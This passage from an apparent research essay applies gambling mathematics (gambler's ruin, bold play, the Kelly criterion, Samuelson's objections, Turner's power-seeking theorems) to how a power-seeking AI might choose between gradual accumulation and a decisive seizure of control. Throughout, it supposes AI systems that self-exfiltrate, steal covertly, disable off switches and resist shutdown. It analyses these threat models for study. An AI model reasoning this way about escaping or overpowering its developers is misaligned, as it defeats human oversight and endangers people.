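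Jarne Ornia and colleagues also proved some general results. An agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral, because neither ruin nor clipping can affect it. A budget greater than the worst possible loss times the number of rounds left is always enough. An agent with a small budget and a long horizon tends to choose whatever gives it the best chance of survival. If the budget is small and the horizon short, it chooses the action with the best upside, however bad the losses could be. They call the last two patterns risk-averse and risk-seeking. The agent's utility is linear throughout, so they point out that these terms don't have their usual meaning, which depends on the shape of the utility curve.

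Limited liability can make even a bet with no expected profit attractive. In another of their examples, a player with $1 chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Over three rounds, choosing silver every time leaves the player with $4. The best plan that starts with gold leaves the player with about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for the best plan that starts with silver. Over ten rounds, however, the player should start with silver.

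Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models in 2025, telling them to maximise expected returns. All five chose silver at the start of the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models that could reason at length (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold, and the other two chose silver. The three reasoning models switched to silver when told to answer quickly. The researchers used only a handful of prompts and did not claim that the results carried statistical weight. Because the instructions supplied the goal, the test is better evidence that the models could find the optimal gamble than that they had their own attitude to risk.

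For an AI seeking power, the budget could be money, computing capacity or its developers' trust. A closely watched system that expects to run for years has reason to protect the little trust it has. If it learns that its developers will retire it next week, it may find a desperate attempt worthwhile, even though its goal hasn't changed. The model leaves out much that would matter in practice, since it has only one resource and assumes the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly.

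### Why the odds decide the size of the stake

The agents in these examples value every additional unit equally. Other agents need a fixed amount. Imagine an AI that has 50 units of computing capacity and needs 100 to run a copy of itself outside its developers' control. If less than 100 is useless to it and more than 100 adds nothing, it should simply maximise its chance of reaching 100. (A program trained to win a game by any margin has a goal of the same shape.)

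Probability theorists study this problem through a casino game called *red and black*. The gambler makes even-money bets, winning the stake with probability p and losing it with probability q = 1 − p, until she reaches a target a or has nothing. LibreTexts' *Timid Play* derives her chance of success when every bet is one unit. Let f(x) be that chance when she has x units. After one bet she has either x + 1 or x − 1, so

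f(x) = p × f(x + 1) + q × f(x − 1)

Because p + q = 1, we can split the left side into p × f(x) + q × f(x) and rearrange:

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

Each further unit of starting money thus adds q/p times as much to her chance as the unit before it. The increments form a geometric series. Since f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1, adding them up gives the *gambler's ruin formula*:

f(x) = [1 − (q/p)^x] / [1 − (q/p)^a]

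In a fair game q/p is 1, every increment is the same size, and f(x) is just x/a.

For a gambler who starts halfway to the target, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + (q/p)^x). With 50 units and a 51% chance of winning each bet, (q/p)^50 is about 0.135 and the chance of success is 88%. With a 49% chance, (q/p)^50 is about 7.4 and the chance of success is 12%. For larger stakes, we count the starting amount and the target in stakes instead of units, so 50 units become five stakes of 10.

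| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 100 from 50 at 51% odds | Chance at 49% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 50 (one bet) | 51% | 49% |

A formula in Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains the pattern. Each bet changes the gambler's expected fortune by (2p − 1) times the stake, which is a gain of 2% of the stake at 51% odds and a loss of 2% at 49%. She finishes with either a or nothing, so her expected final fortune is a times her chance of success. It follows that

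chance of success = [x + (2p − 1) × expected total staked] / a

With unit bets, she makes about 1,904 bets on average before the game ends, at either set of odds. A 2% edge on 1,904 units is worth about 38 units, which raises her chance of reaching the target from 50% to 88% if the edge is in her favour and lowers it to 12% if it is against her. With a single bet of 50, the edge applies to only 50 units and changes her chance by one percentage point. She should therefore bet as much as possible in total when the game is favourable and as little as possible when it is unfavourable.

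In both columns of the table, the gambler wants only to maximise her chance of reaching the same target. A change of two percentage points in the odds switches her best strategy from hundreds of tiny bets to one bet of everything she has. Similarly, an AI that stakes everything on one move might have a fixed target and believe it would gradually lose a long contest, so we could not conclude from the move that it liked risk.

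This reasoning depends on 50 units being worthless to the gambler. If stopping at 50 gave her more than 49% of the utility of reaching 100, she would not play the unfavourable game. It also depends on small bets risking only small losses, whereas each of the hundred covert thefts put everything at risk.

The agent also has to know whether its chance of winning each bet is above or below 50%. If it thinks 51% and 49% are equally likely, unit bets give it a 50% chance of reaching its target, as does a single large bet. Small bets would let it learn the odds, but only slowly. It would take about 2,500 bets for the gap between 51% and 49% to equal two standard deviations of the observed win rate, and the game lasts only about 1,904 bets on average. An AI weighing a contest with people would probably have far less evidence than that.

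### When bold play is best

In *bold play*, a gambler always stakes her whole fortune or the amount she still needs to reach her target, whichever is smaller. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when her chance of winning each bet is below one half, no strategy gives her a higher probability of eventually reaching the target (Schweinsberg, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). With a 49% chance of winning each bet, a bold gambler who starts with 25 units and needs 100 has to win twice in a row, which happens 24% of the time. If she bet one unit at a time, her chance would be about 3%.

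The theorem applies to independent bets with constant odds, where the gambler may stake any amount she has and faces no deadline. Dubins and Savage extended it to games with other payouts, as long as the bets lose money on average. LibreTexts' *Optimal Strategies* shows that bold play is not the only optimal strategy. A gambler with 30 units can stake 20 to reach 50, holding back 10, and play boldly from there. Her chance of reaching 100 is the same as if she had staked all 30 at once, so keeping something in reserve can be optimal even in a losing game.

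Limits on the stake can make bold play suboptimal. Suppose a gambler has 49 units, needs 100, and may stake at most 30. Bold play has her bet 30. If she loses, she has 19, and three wins would take her to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. If she bets 29 instead and loses, she has 20, and three wins would take her to 40, 70 and 100. When the odds are bad enough, betting 29 is better because she is so unlikely to get the fourth win she would need after losing 30. Schweinsberg proved that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, the gambler can improve her chances by departing from bold play whenever the odds are unfavourable.

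Dubins showed that bold play also need not be optimal if the chance of winning depends on the gambler's fortune. This exception matters more for AI, because an AI's odds in a confrontation would probably improve as it gained resources. Suppose an AI has 50 units and needs 100. It wins 49% of its bets when it has fewer than 60 units and 90% when it has 60 or more. Staking all 50 units gives it a 49% chance of reaching 100. It could instead stake 10 to try to reach 60 and, if it lost, stake 20 of its remaining 40 to try again. At 60, it would stake 40 to reach 100. This plan succeeds at least 66% of the time, even though its first bets are unfavourable. An AI in this position would want to build up strength before acting decisively.

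In favourable games with a minimum bet, staking the minimum every time maximises the gambler's chance of reaching her target. Without a minimum, she can bring that chance as close to certainty as she likes by making her bets small enough, but smaller bets take longer to reach the target. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, consider a gambler who has $100, wants $200 and wins 60% of her bets. One-dollar bets make success almost certain but take 500 rounds on average. Betting about a tenth of her money each time still succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds. Betting everything at once takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time.

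A short deadline can make large stakes optimal even when the odds are good. Ekhad and Zeilberger find the best stake by working backwards from the deadline. With one or two rounds left, this gambler's best chance of reaching her target is 60%, which she gets by staking everything. With three rounds, she can raise it to 64.8% by staking $50 first. A longer deadline gives her more opportunities to use her edge. For an AI with a fixed target, how much time it has could therefore matter as much as the odds.

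### Animals that need enough food to survive

Foraging animals can face a fixed target too. A small bird that eats too little during the day may die overnight, and food beyond what it needs may do it little good. Suppose the bird needs 100 units of food a day and can feed at either of two sites. Its daily intake is normally distributed with the same mean at both sites, but the standard deviation is 5 units at one and 20 at the other.

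If the mean is 110, the bird gets enough food 98% of the time at the steadier site and 69% of the time at the more variable one. If the mean is 90, the chances are 2% and 31%. A bird that maximises its chance of survival should choose the steadier site when it expects to get enough food and the more variable one when it doesn't. Biologists call this the *energy-budget rule*.

The first experiment, by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam in 1980, seemed to confirm the idea. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, they let yellow-eyed juncos, a small bird, choose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that varied around the same average. The birds preferred the constant feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. The biologist David Stephens soon formalised the rule.

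Later evidence was much weaker. Bateson (1997) described the rule as the most often tested prediction of risk-sensitive foraging theory, and found that evidence for the theory remained scarce. Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013), in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm*, reviewed three decades of research. Most studies had failed to find the predicted switch from avoiding risk to seeking it, and the share of failures had grown over time, despite a likely bias towards publishing positive results. Kacelnik and El Mouden also thought that researchers should not have expected the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because they had implausibly assumed that the animals knew all the probabilities.

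Some results go in the opposite direction. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* (2011), well-fed mice were indifferent between a constant and a variable supply of sugar solution, while mice deprived of food or water avoided the variable one. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) came closer to the prediction. They avoided variable food patches when the travel time between patches was short and became indifferent when it was long, but they did not come to prefer them. According to *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, animals usually avoid variation in the amount of food but almost always prefer variation in how long they must wait for it, which the simple rule doesn't explain.

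Part of the problem may be that researchers treat the rule as all-or-nothing. In *On the origin of risk sensitivity*, Lim and colleagues proposed a gradual version, in which the strength of the preference depends on how far the animal is from its requirement. If the bird in the example above expects 200 units, it will survive at either site, and if it expects 10, it will almost certainly die at either. The choice of site makes much difference to its survival only between these extremes. An AI that is very far short of its target, or has comfortably passed it, would likewise have little reason to care about variance, and minor drawbacks of an option could decide what it does.

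The animal experiments are a reason for caution in using the mathematics of the fixed target to predict behaviour, although they do not undermine the mathematics itself. Natural selection has presumably favoured animals that find enough food, yet these animals often fail to make the choices that are optimal in a simple model. An AI with a fixed target could fail in the same way, especially if it had to learn the odds from experience.

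### Would most goals make an AI avoid shutdown?

Ruin deters an agent only if the agent has something to gain by continuing. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about how common this is across possible goals. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) restates their main results and argues that they give little support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

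The theorems concern *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states, its options depend only on its current state, and each state carries a reward. The agent discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step it has to wait. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can achieve from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at whatever goal the agent turns out to have.

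Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. More exactly, if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with some states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach by other routes, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal.

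Shutdown is the extreme case of having few options, because it leads only to itself. Suppose an agent can move to any of three states and stay there for good, or enter permanent shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, counting shutdown. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent avoids it in the other 18. With more states to choose from, the agent would avoid shutdown in a higher proportion of the assignments.

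If these results carry over, many real AI systems would have a reason to avoid ruin, but they could do that either by accumulating power gradually or by acting decisively. An AI could avoid shutdown by working so reliably that nobody wanted to turn it off, or by disabling its off switch in one risky move. The four-state example depends only on which state has the highest reward, but the choice between a safe job and a risky seizure of power also depends on how much better one outcome is than another and how likely each one is.

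An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also examines, has a similar gap. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe. They proved that it will strip resources from a region it doesn't care about if it can use them to gain more utility elsewhere. But the theorem covers only strategies that always return at least the resources the agent invests. It therefore shows that such an agent would take resources when doing so is safe, but not what it would risk to get them.

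Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems do not show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The fear of AI takeover needs that claim, and not just the much weaker one that power would be useful to those agents. Thorstad could use more money, but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too. The theorems are even compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it regards shutdown as best.

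Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as though nobody had chosen them. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. If the moral values of these acts were shuffled at random, helping would usually be the wrong choice, but this gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Developers likewise try to choose rewards that produce good behaviour. They may fail, but Thorstad thinks anyone who expects them to fail must argue for it separately.

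The most damaging objection relies on a hypothetical alternative to shutdown called Dreamland, in which developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states. An agent that enters the network can move freely within it but can never leave, and all it does there is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the theorems' reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland.

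One could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and we can no longer infer from shutdown being only one state that agents will avoid it. One could instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers have an easy way to make them harmless. The caps on copies of a genome raised the same difficulty, since the answer there also depended on how we counted.

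Another objection is that the agent in the models is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet it attaches rewards directly to states and cannot weigh reasons for and against its actions. Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli conjectured in 2022 that the results would extend to trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Thorstad replies that their conjecture goes well beyond what they proved.

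These objections weaken the case that AIs will generally want to avoid shutdown, but the arithmetic of ruin still applies to any AI that does. A system that wants to spend decades making paperclips loses those decades if its developers delete it, however we count states. Thorstad's critique raises doubts about how many of the AIs that people build will have goals like that, and how much they would do to protect them.

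Thorstad also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow on what can be inferred about an AI's behaviour if we assume very little about its designers. Gallow found only three tendencies: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. The last does not clearly favour gradual, low-variance accumulation, because an AI that shares the world with people leaves much of its future to their decisions, and a successful seizure of power would remove that uncertainty. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, since it might leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

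## Gambles that repeat and compound

Most of the gambles discussed so far add or subtract a fixed amount of resources. In practice, resources often compound. An AI that earns money can spend it on computing capacity and use that to earn more, so if it loses money today, it also loses whatever it would have gained by investing it. Some argue that a long series of such gambles gives every agent a reason to be careful, while others argue that repetition should make agents risk-neutral.

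### Why the average and the typical outcome separate

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) consider a bet on a fair coin that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. A player who starts with $1 has $1.05 on average after one toss. After two tosses there are four equally likely results: $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 and $0.36. The average has risen to about $1.10, but three of the four results leave the player with less than the original $1.

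One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. A player who gets equal numbers of each therefore loses about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, the average player has about $130, the median player has half a cent, and only about 14% of players are ahead. A few players who got far more heads than tails hold almost all the money, which raises the average.

If each toss instead added 50 cents or took away 40 cents, the average and the median after 100 tosses would both be $6. The gap appears only when gains and losses multiply. To describe the typical path in that case, we take logarithms, which turn products into sums. The *growth rate* is the average change in the logarithm of wealth per round. Over many independent rounds, the law of large numbers makes a player's actual growth rate settle near this average. For the coin, it is

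½ × ln(1.5) + ½ × ln(0.6) = −0.053

When changes are small, a change in the logarithm is nearly the same as a percentage change, so this is a loss of about 5% a toss. (Biologists use the same average, under the name geometric mean fitness, for populations that multiply from one generation to the next.)

### How much to stake

A player who can choose the size of each stake can do much better. Suppose an agent wins an even-money bet 60% of the time and stakes a fraction f of its wealth in every round. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so its growth rate is

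g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest where its derivative is zero:

0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f)

Multiplying out gives 0.6 − 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.4f, so f = 0.2. This is the *Kelly fraction*. For any favourable even-money bet, it equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Growth rate | Average wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
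|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 13,800 | 0.03 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 83 million | 0 |

Average wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2f a round, where f is the fraction of wealth staked, so a larger stake always raises the average. Median wealth is highest when the agent stakes 20% each round. Above about 39%, the typical agent loses money even though the bet favours it. Staking everything gives the highest average, but the agent then has money left after 100 rounds only if it wins every bet, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^22.

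An agent with linear utility that can play 100 rounds, and can use any amount of wealth equally well, should stake everything each time. It will almost certainly end with nothing, but the choice is right by its own standards. It values wealth in proportion to the amount, so the tiny chance of about 10^30 units outweighs the likely loss.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, a paper on communication theory, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before other people know them. If the wire never makes errors, the gambler should bet everything. If it sometimes does, betting everything still maximises expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing so indefinitely will go broke with probability one.

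Kelly proved that in a game that never ends, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximising fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The proof covers only strategies that keep the same fraction throughout, and the gambler must be able to reinvest winnings and vary the size of the bets. Someone who is allowed to bet only one dollar a week and cannot reinvest should maximise expected winnings on each bet, because the gains add up rather than compound.

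In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Breiman extended the comparison to strategies that change with past results. He proved that when the target fortune is very large, the growth-optimal strategy reaches it in fewer rounds on average than any essentially different strategy. No other strategy's lead over it can grow without limit, and one that keeps departing from it by enough will fall further behind without limit. In the coin-tossing game, the growth-optimal strategy also has nearly the best possible chance of reaching a given target by a deadline many rounds away. These results assume independent rounds, known and constant odds, and infinitely divisible money.

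The growth-optimal strategy may take very many rounds to outperform a more cautious one. An agent that stakes 20% on the 60% bet needs more than 1,000 rounds before it has a 95% chance of being ahead of one that stakes 10%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes the same point about risky business ventures and undiversified speculative investments.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Of 1,000 simulated gamblers who staked the Kelly fraction, 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 failed to make a profit, and the unluckiest turned $1,000 into $18. Among gamblers who staked half the Kelly fraction, only 46 failed to make a profit, but only one multiplied their money a hundredfold. Staking the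 Kelly fraction, which is the growth-optimal strategy, therefore still has high variance and is cautious only compared with staking more.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson denied that every agent should maximise growth. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he agreed that over a long sequence of gambles, a growth-maximising agent will almost certainly finish with more wealth, and so more utility, than an agent that follows another strategy. But this does not mean that maximising growth gives the highest *expected* utility, because the rare sequences in which it does worse can matter more than all the others.

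Take the agent with square-root utility from the earlier examples. Its best stake f on the 60% bet satisfies

(1 + f) / (1 − f) = (0.6 / 0.4)²

which gives about 38%. It should stake this share in every round, whether there is one round left or a million. Its median wealth after 100 rounds is only 1.1 times what it started with, compared with 7.5 times for the Kelly strategy. Yet it regards the Kelly strategy as no better than a sure twentyfold increase, and its own strategy as equivalent to a sure fiftyfold increase. If we told this agent that it would almost certainly end up poorer than a Kelly gambler, it would have no reason to change its stake.

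An agent can also be more cautious than the Kelly criterion, staking about 10% each round if its relative risk aversion is 2. Only logarithmic utility, with a relative risk aversion of 1, leads to exactly 20%. Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 in a paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He insisted that more rounds "will not (say it again, not) make me change my mind", as quoted in the blog post *some random thoughts on growth optimal* (2021).

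*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) works out which rare sequences matter to agents with constant relative risk aversion that choose a strategy once and follow it for a very long time. Such an agent behaves like a Kelly gambler with distorted beliefs. The square-root agent stakes what a Kelly gambler would stake if it expected to win 69% of its bets, because unusually lucky sequences contribute most of its expected utility. An agent with relative risk aversion above 1 acts as though its odds were worse than they are.

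The distortion lasts however long the horizon is, and it makes runs of good and bad years important. If one bad year makes another more likely, a long period contains fewer effectively independent draws, and extreme sequences become more common. Eden and colleagues found that this clustering makes agents with relative risk aversion above 1 worse off, even when the typical path stays the same. An AI that expected long spells of human hostility could therefore be worse off even if it expected good years to be just as common overall.

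Samuelson's 1971 paper showed that no strategy with a constant stake is optimal for agents whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor. Such agents usually do best by taking more risk than a Kelly gambler when poor and less when rich. An AI with a goal it could fully satisfy would fall into this group.

Ziemba, who has long defended Kelly's approach, conceded that Samuelson's points were theoretically correct and argued only that the strategy is useful in practice. Even for people who care about long-term growth, the choice of criterion is unsettled. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the growth rate by its standard deviation and, for the same 60% bet, recommends not betting at all.

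### Ergodicity economics

Peters and Gell-Mann make the more ambitious claim that a rational agent should maximise the growth of its wealth over time, because it lives through one sequence of events and has no access to the average over parallel lives. They call an observable *ergodic* if its average over time for one individual converges to its expected value. Wealth that compounds is not ergodic, as the coin shows. Maximising growth over time means maximising expected wealth when gains add up and expected logarithmic wealth when they multiply. On this view, the logarithm comes from how gambles repeat, and an agent needs no utility function.

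If this were right, we could predict an AI's attitude to risk from its environment alone, without knowing its goals. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people behave this way. Eighteen participants started each of two days with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and learned how various images changed their wealth. On one day the images added or subtracted money, and on the other they multiplied it. The participants then chose between pairs of gambles 312 times a day, without seeing the results. At the end of each day, the researchers applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to their wealth.

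The theory predicts a relative risk aversion of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. Meder and colleagues estimated about 0.15 and 1.15. The results were more mixed for a smaller set of choices in which linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. Participants chose in line with logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, but they split almost evenly on the additive day, when the theory predicts they would follow linear utility.

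The experiment is good evidence that the way gambles repeat can change people's choices, but weaker evidence that people maximise growth. The sample was small, and the researchers capped the payout at 2,000 kroner a day. A participant who knew about the cap had a reason to avoid gambles with very large gains, and the largest gains came on the multiplicative day.

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) criticised a later paper by Peters. Erasmus School of Economics, where Wakker and Wang were researchers, presented the critique as a refutation of the claim that Peters's theory could replace all of economics. Its article, *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal*, blamed that claim on "elementary misunderstandings".

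Expected utility theory can handle compounding. An economist works out how a strategy's gains multiply, finds the probability of each final level of wealth and applies the agent's utility function. This procedure doesn't require wealth to be ergodic. The expected value describes how an agent weighs its own possible futures, so it doesn't assume that parallel players exist. Peters and Gell-Mann can reply that maximising growth is a better definition of rationality, but they then have to explain why the square-root agent should accept lower expected utility in exchange for higher median wealth.

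Peters and Gell-Mann's theory also has little to offer on decisive action. They say their methods give little insight into one-shot gambles, such as a bet on a coin toss after which the player will die. An AI that expects deletion if its bid for control fails, and no further contests if it succeeds, faces a very similar gamble.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

Selection may still make growth-maximising agents common, even if they are no more rational than other agents. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled a market in which investors repeatedly bet on uncertain events. If all investors save at the same rate, one who knows the odds and maximises expected logarithmic wealth comes to hold almost all the market's wealth when the others use different rules. An investor with accurate beliefs and square-root utility can lose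 out to this investor despite choosing rationally. An investor with another utility function can also survive if mistaken beliefs happen to bring its bets close to the growth-maximising ones.

This result predicts which investors will be rich after a long time, but gives them no reason to change what they want. It suggests that if many AI systems invested and reinvested for long enough, most of the resources would belong to those that behave like Kelly gamblers. It is much less informative about the first capable systems, which will not have been through that selection process.

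Even as an account of selection, the result holds only in some markets. In later work (2006), Blume and Easley modeled investors who could choose how much to save and could trade claims on every possible event. In an economy of limited size, survival depended on investors' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

### Does power compound like wealth?

Money and computing capacity come closest to meeting Kelly's conditions, because an AI could divide them finely, put part of them into a venture and reinvest the profit. Trust fits less well, because a system may earn it over many small tasks and lose all of it through one discovered lie. The system also can't put 20% of its developers' trust at risk while keeping the rest safe.

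#### Stakes that cannot be divided

If an AI can bet only in multiples of 10 units, the 60% bet raises its growth rate only when 10 units is less than about 39% of its wealth. It should refuse the bet if it has 20 units and accept if it has 30, so accumulating resources can make it more willing to take a particular risk.

Covert moves against developers are an extreme case because each one, like the covert thefts, risks everything. A strict growth-maximiser would refuse any move with even a one in a billion chance of deletion. But an AI that does nothing might also be deleted. If every option carries some chance of deletion, every option has a growth rate of minus infinity, and the criterion can't rank them. A real AI would need some other way to weigh deletion against other outcomes, which brings back the question of its utility function.

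#### A ceiling on total resources

The case for staking everything relied on winning sequences that multiply wealth by 10^30, but an AI that already controls 1% of the world's resources can multiply its share by at most 100. At a growth rate of 2.0% a round, it would typically reach that limit in about 230 rounds. With the more cautious 10% stake, it would take about 305.

A ceiling like this can make even a risk-neutral agent careful. If the agent has favourable odds and unlimited time, and cares only about its eventual share, it does best with small bets, like a gambler with good odds and a fixed target. If it staked everything each time, it would have to win six times in a row just to reach 64%, and the chance of that is about 5%. This reverses the result for unlimited wealth, although the agent's utility is linear in both cases.

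The argument fails if the AI's odds are bad or its time is short. It also ignores other actors' growth, which matters because power is partly relative. An AI whose resources grow by 2% a year will lose ground if everyone else's grow by 3%, and it will never reach the ceiling, whatever it stakes, if its best growth rate stays below theirs. The rounds are also unlikely to be independent, since people who notice an AI gaining influence may start to resist it.

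#### A single final contest

Kelly acknowledged that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. Suppose an AI wants resources only for one last contest with its opponents. Suppose also that its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined resources, a common assumption in economic models of conflict. Just before the contest, it can take the 60% bet once more, while its opponents' resources stay the same.

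If the AI has resources w and its opponents have R, its chance of winning after a gain or loss of x is (w ± x) / (w ± x + R). The stake that maximises its expected chance of winning is about 10% of the combined resources, w + R. An AI as strong as its opponents should therefore stake about 20% of what it has, the same share as a Kelly gambler. An AI nine times as strong should stake about 11%, and one with a ninth of its opponents' resources should stake everything.

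The AI's final goal and the odds of the bet are the same in all three cases. A weak AI takes a large risk because it would probably lose the contest anyway, and a strong one protects its lead. The pattern depends on the assumed link between resources and victory, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. But it is a reason to doubt that an AI would keep its stake constant before a final confrontation.

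### Would repetition make an AI risk-neutral?

Some people argue instead that good and bad luck even out in the long run, so an agent that will face many gambles should take the option with the highest expected value each time.

Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described a colleague who reasoned along these lines. Samuelson offered to bet $200 against the colleague's $100 on a coin toss. The colleague declined, but was willing to make 100 such bets, which together would have an expected profit of $5,000 and a less than one in a thousand chance of losing money.

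Samuelson proved that this pair of choices is inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 bets, the colleague would by assumption refuse the last one, whatever has happened so far, so having to make it lowers expected utility. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first. A series makes losses less likely, but it raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000.

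A footnote makes an important exception for someone who refuses the bet when poor but might accept it when richer. That person may be right to accept a long series. An agent with logarithmic utility, for example, takes a single bet only if it has more than $200. Whelan (2024) showed in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that agents whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer have threshold levels of wealth above which they accept a given number of favourable gambles. Agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) have no such threshold, because their wealth does not affect which gambles they accept. If they refuse a single bet, they also refuse any series of such bets.

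Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together, these have the same expected profit as the original bet, $50, but reduce the standard deviation from $150 to $15. Any agent with a smooth utility curve will accept favourable bets if they are small enough. The long-run argument is therefore sound when an agent divides a fixed risk into many independent parts, but not when it adds more risks of the same size. An AI might be almost risk-neutral about thousands of minor decisions and still be very averse to gambling everything on a seizure of power.

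Repetition has more effect on an agent whose risk aversion comes from giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose its utility is linear and it uses Buchak's rule with R(p) = p². It values Samuelson's single bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, and refuses. It values the 100 bets as a package at about $4,150 and accepts. Its caution depends on whether it evaluates its choices one at a time or all together, so a developer who tests it only on single gambles could misjudge it.

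#### Many copies of the same agent

An agent could also get the benefit of repetition from copies that face the same choice at the same time. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson makes an argument of this kind in *Can an Evidentialist Be Risk-Averse?* (2022), using *evidential decision theory*, on which an agent should judge an act by what the act would be evidence for. A big enough universe probably contains a huge number of agents very similar to you who are making the same decision, so your choosing a gamble is evidence that they choose it too. If the outcomes of their gambles are independent, the total is almost certain to be close to the number of agents times the expected value of one gamble. Wilkinson concludes that, on plausible assumptions about the universe, a risk-averse evidentialist ranks options morally just as a risk-neutral one would.

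The conclusion applies to agents that care about the total across all these places. An AI that wants control only of its own surroundings gains nothing from a distant copy's success. An AI that rejects evidential decision theory may also think its choice has no bearing on what distant copies do. Near-certainty about the total won't persuade every expected-utility maximiser either, because Samuelson's proof applies to independent gambles whether they happen one after another or all at once.

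The argument works only if the copies' *choices* are correlated and their *outcomes* are independent. Suppose 1,000 copies each make an attempt with a 20% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the share that succeeds has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 28 points, and adding more copies hardly reduces it. With perfect correlation it is 40 points, the same as for a single attempt.

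Copies of one AI model in the same world would probably have highly correlated outcomes. They would share blind spots and face similar safeguards, so if one copy was wrong about those safeguards, all of them would be. They would also be competing for the same prize. If one failed attempt led people to shut down every copy, further attempts would add risks, as Samuelson warned, rather than divide one risk into smaller ones.

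In ordinary investments the copies could gain a great deal by pooling resources. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that expected values can matter to members of a large group that shares its resources. With their coin, a single player loses about 5% a toss. If three copies toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after each round, that wealth grows by about 1.6% a round, and with 100 copies it grows by nearly 5%. If all the copies depend on the same toss, pooling changes nothing and their wealth still shrinks by about 5% a round.

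## Bet-hedging in evolution and whether it carries over to AI

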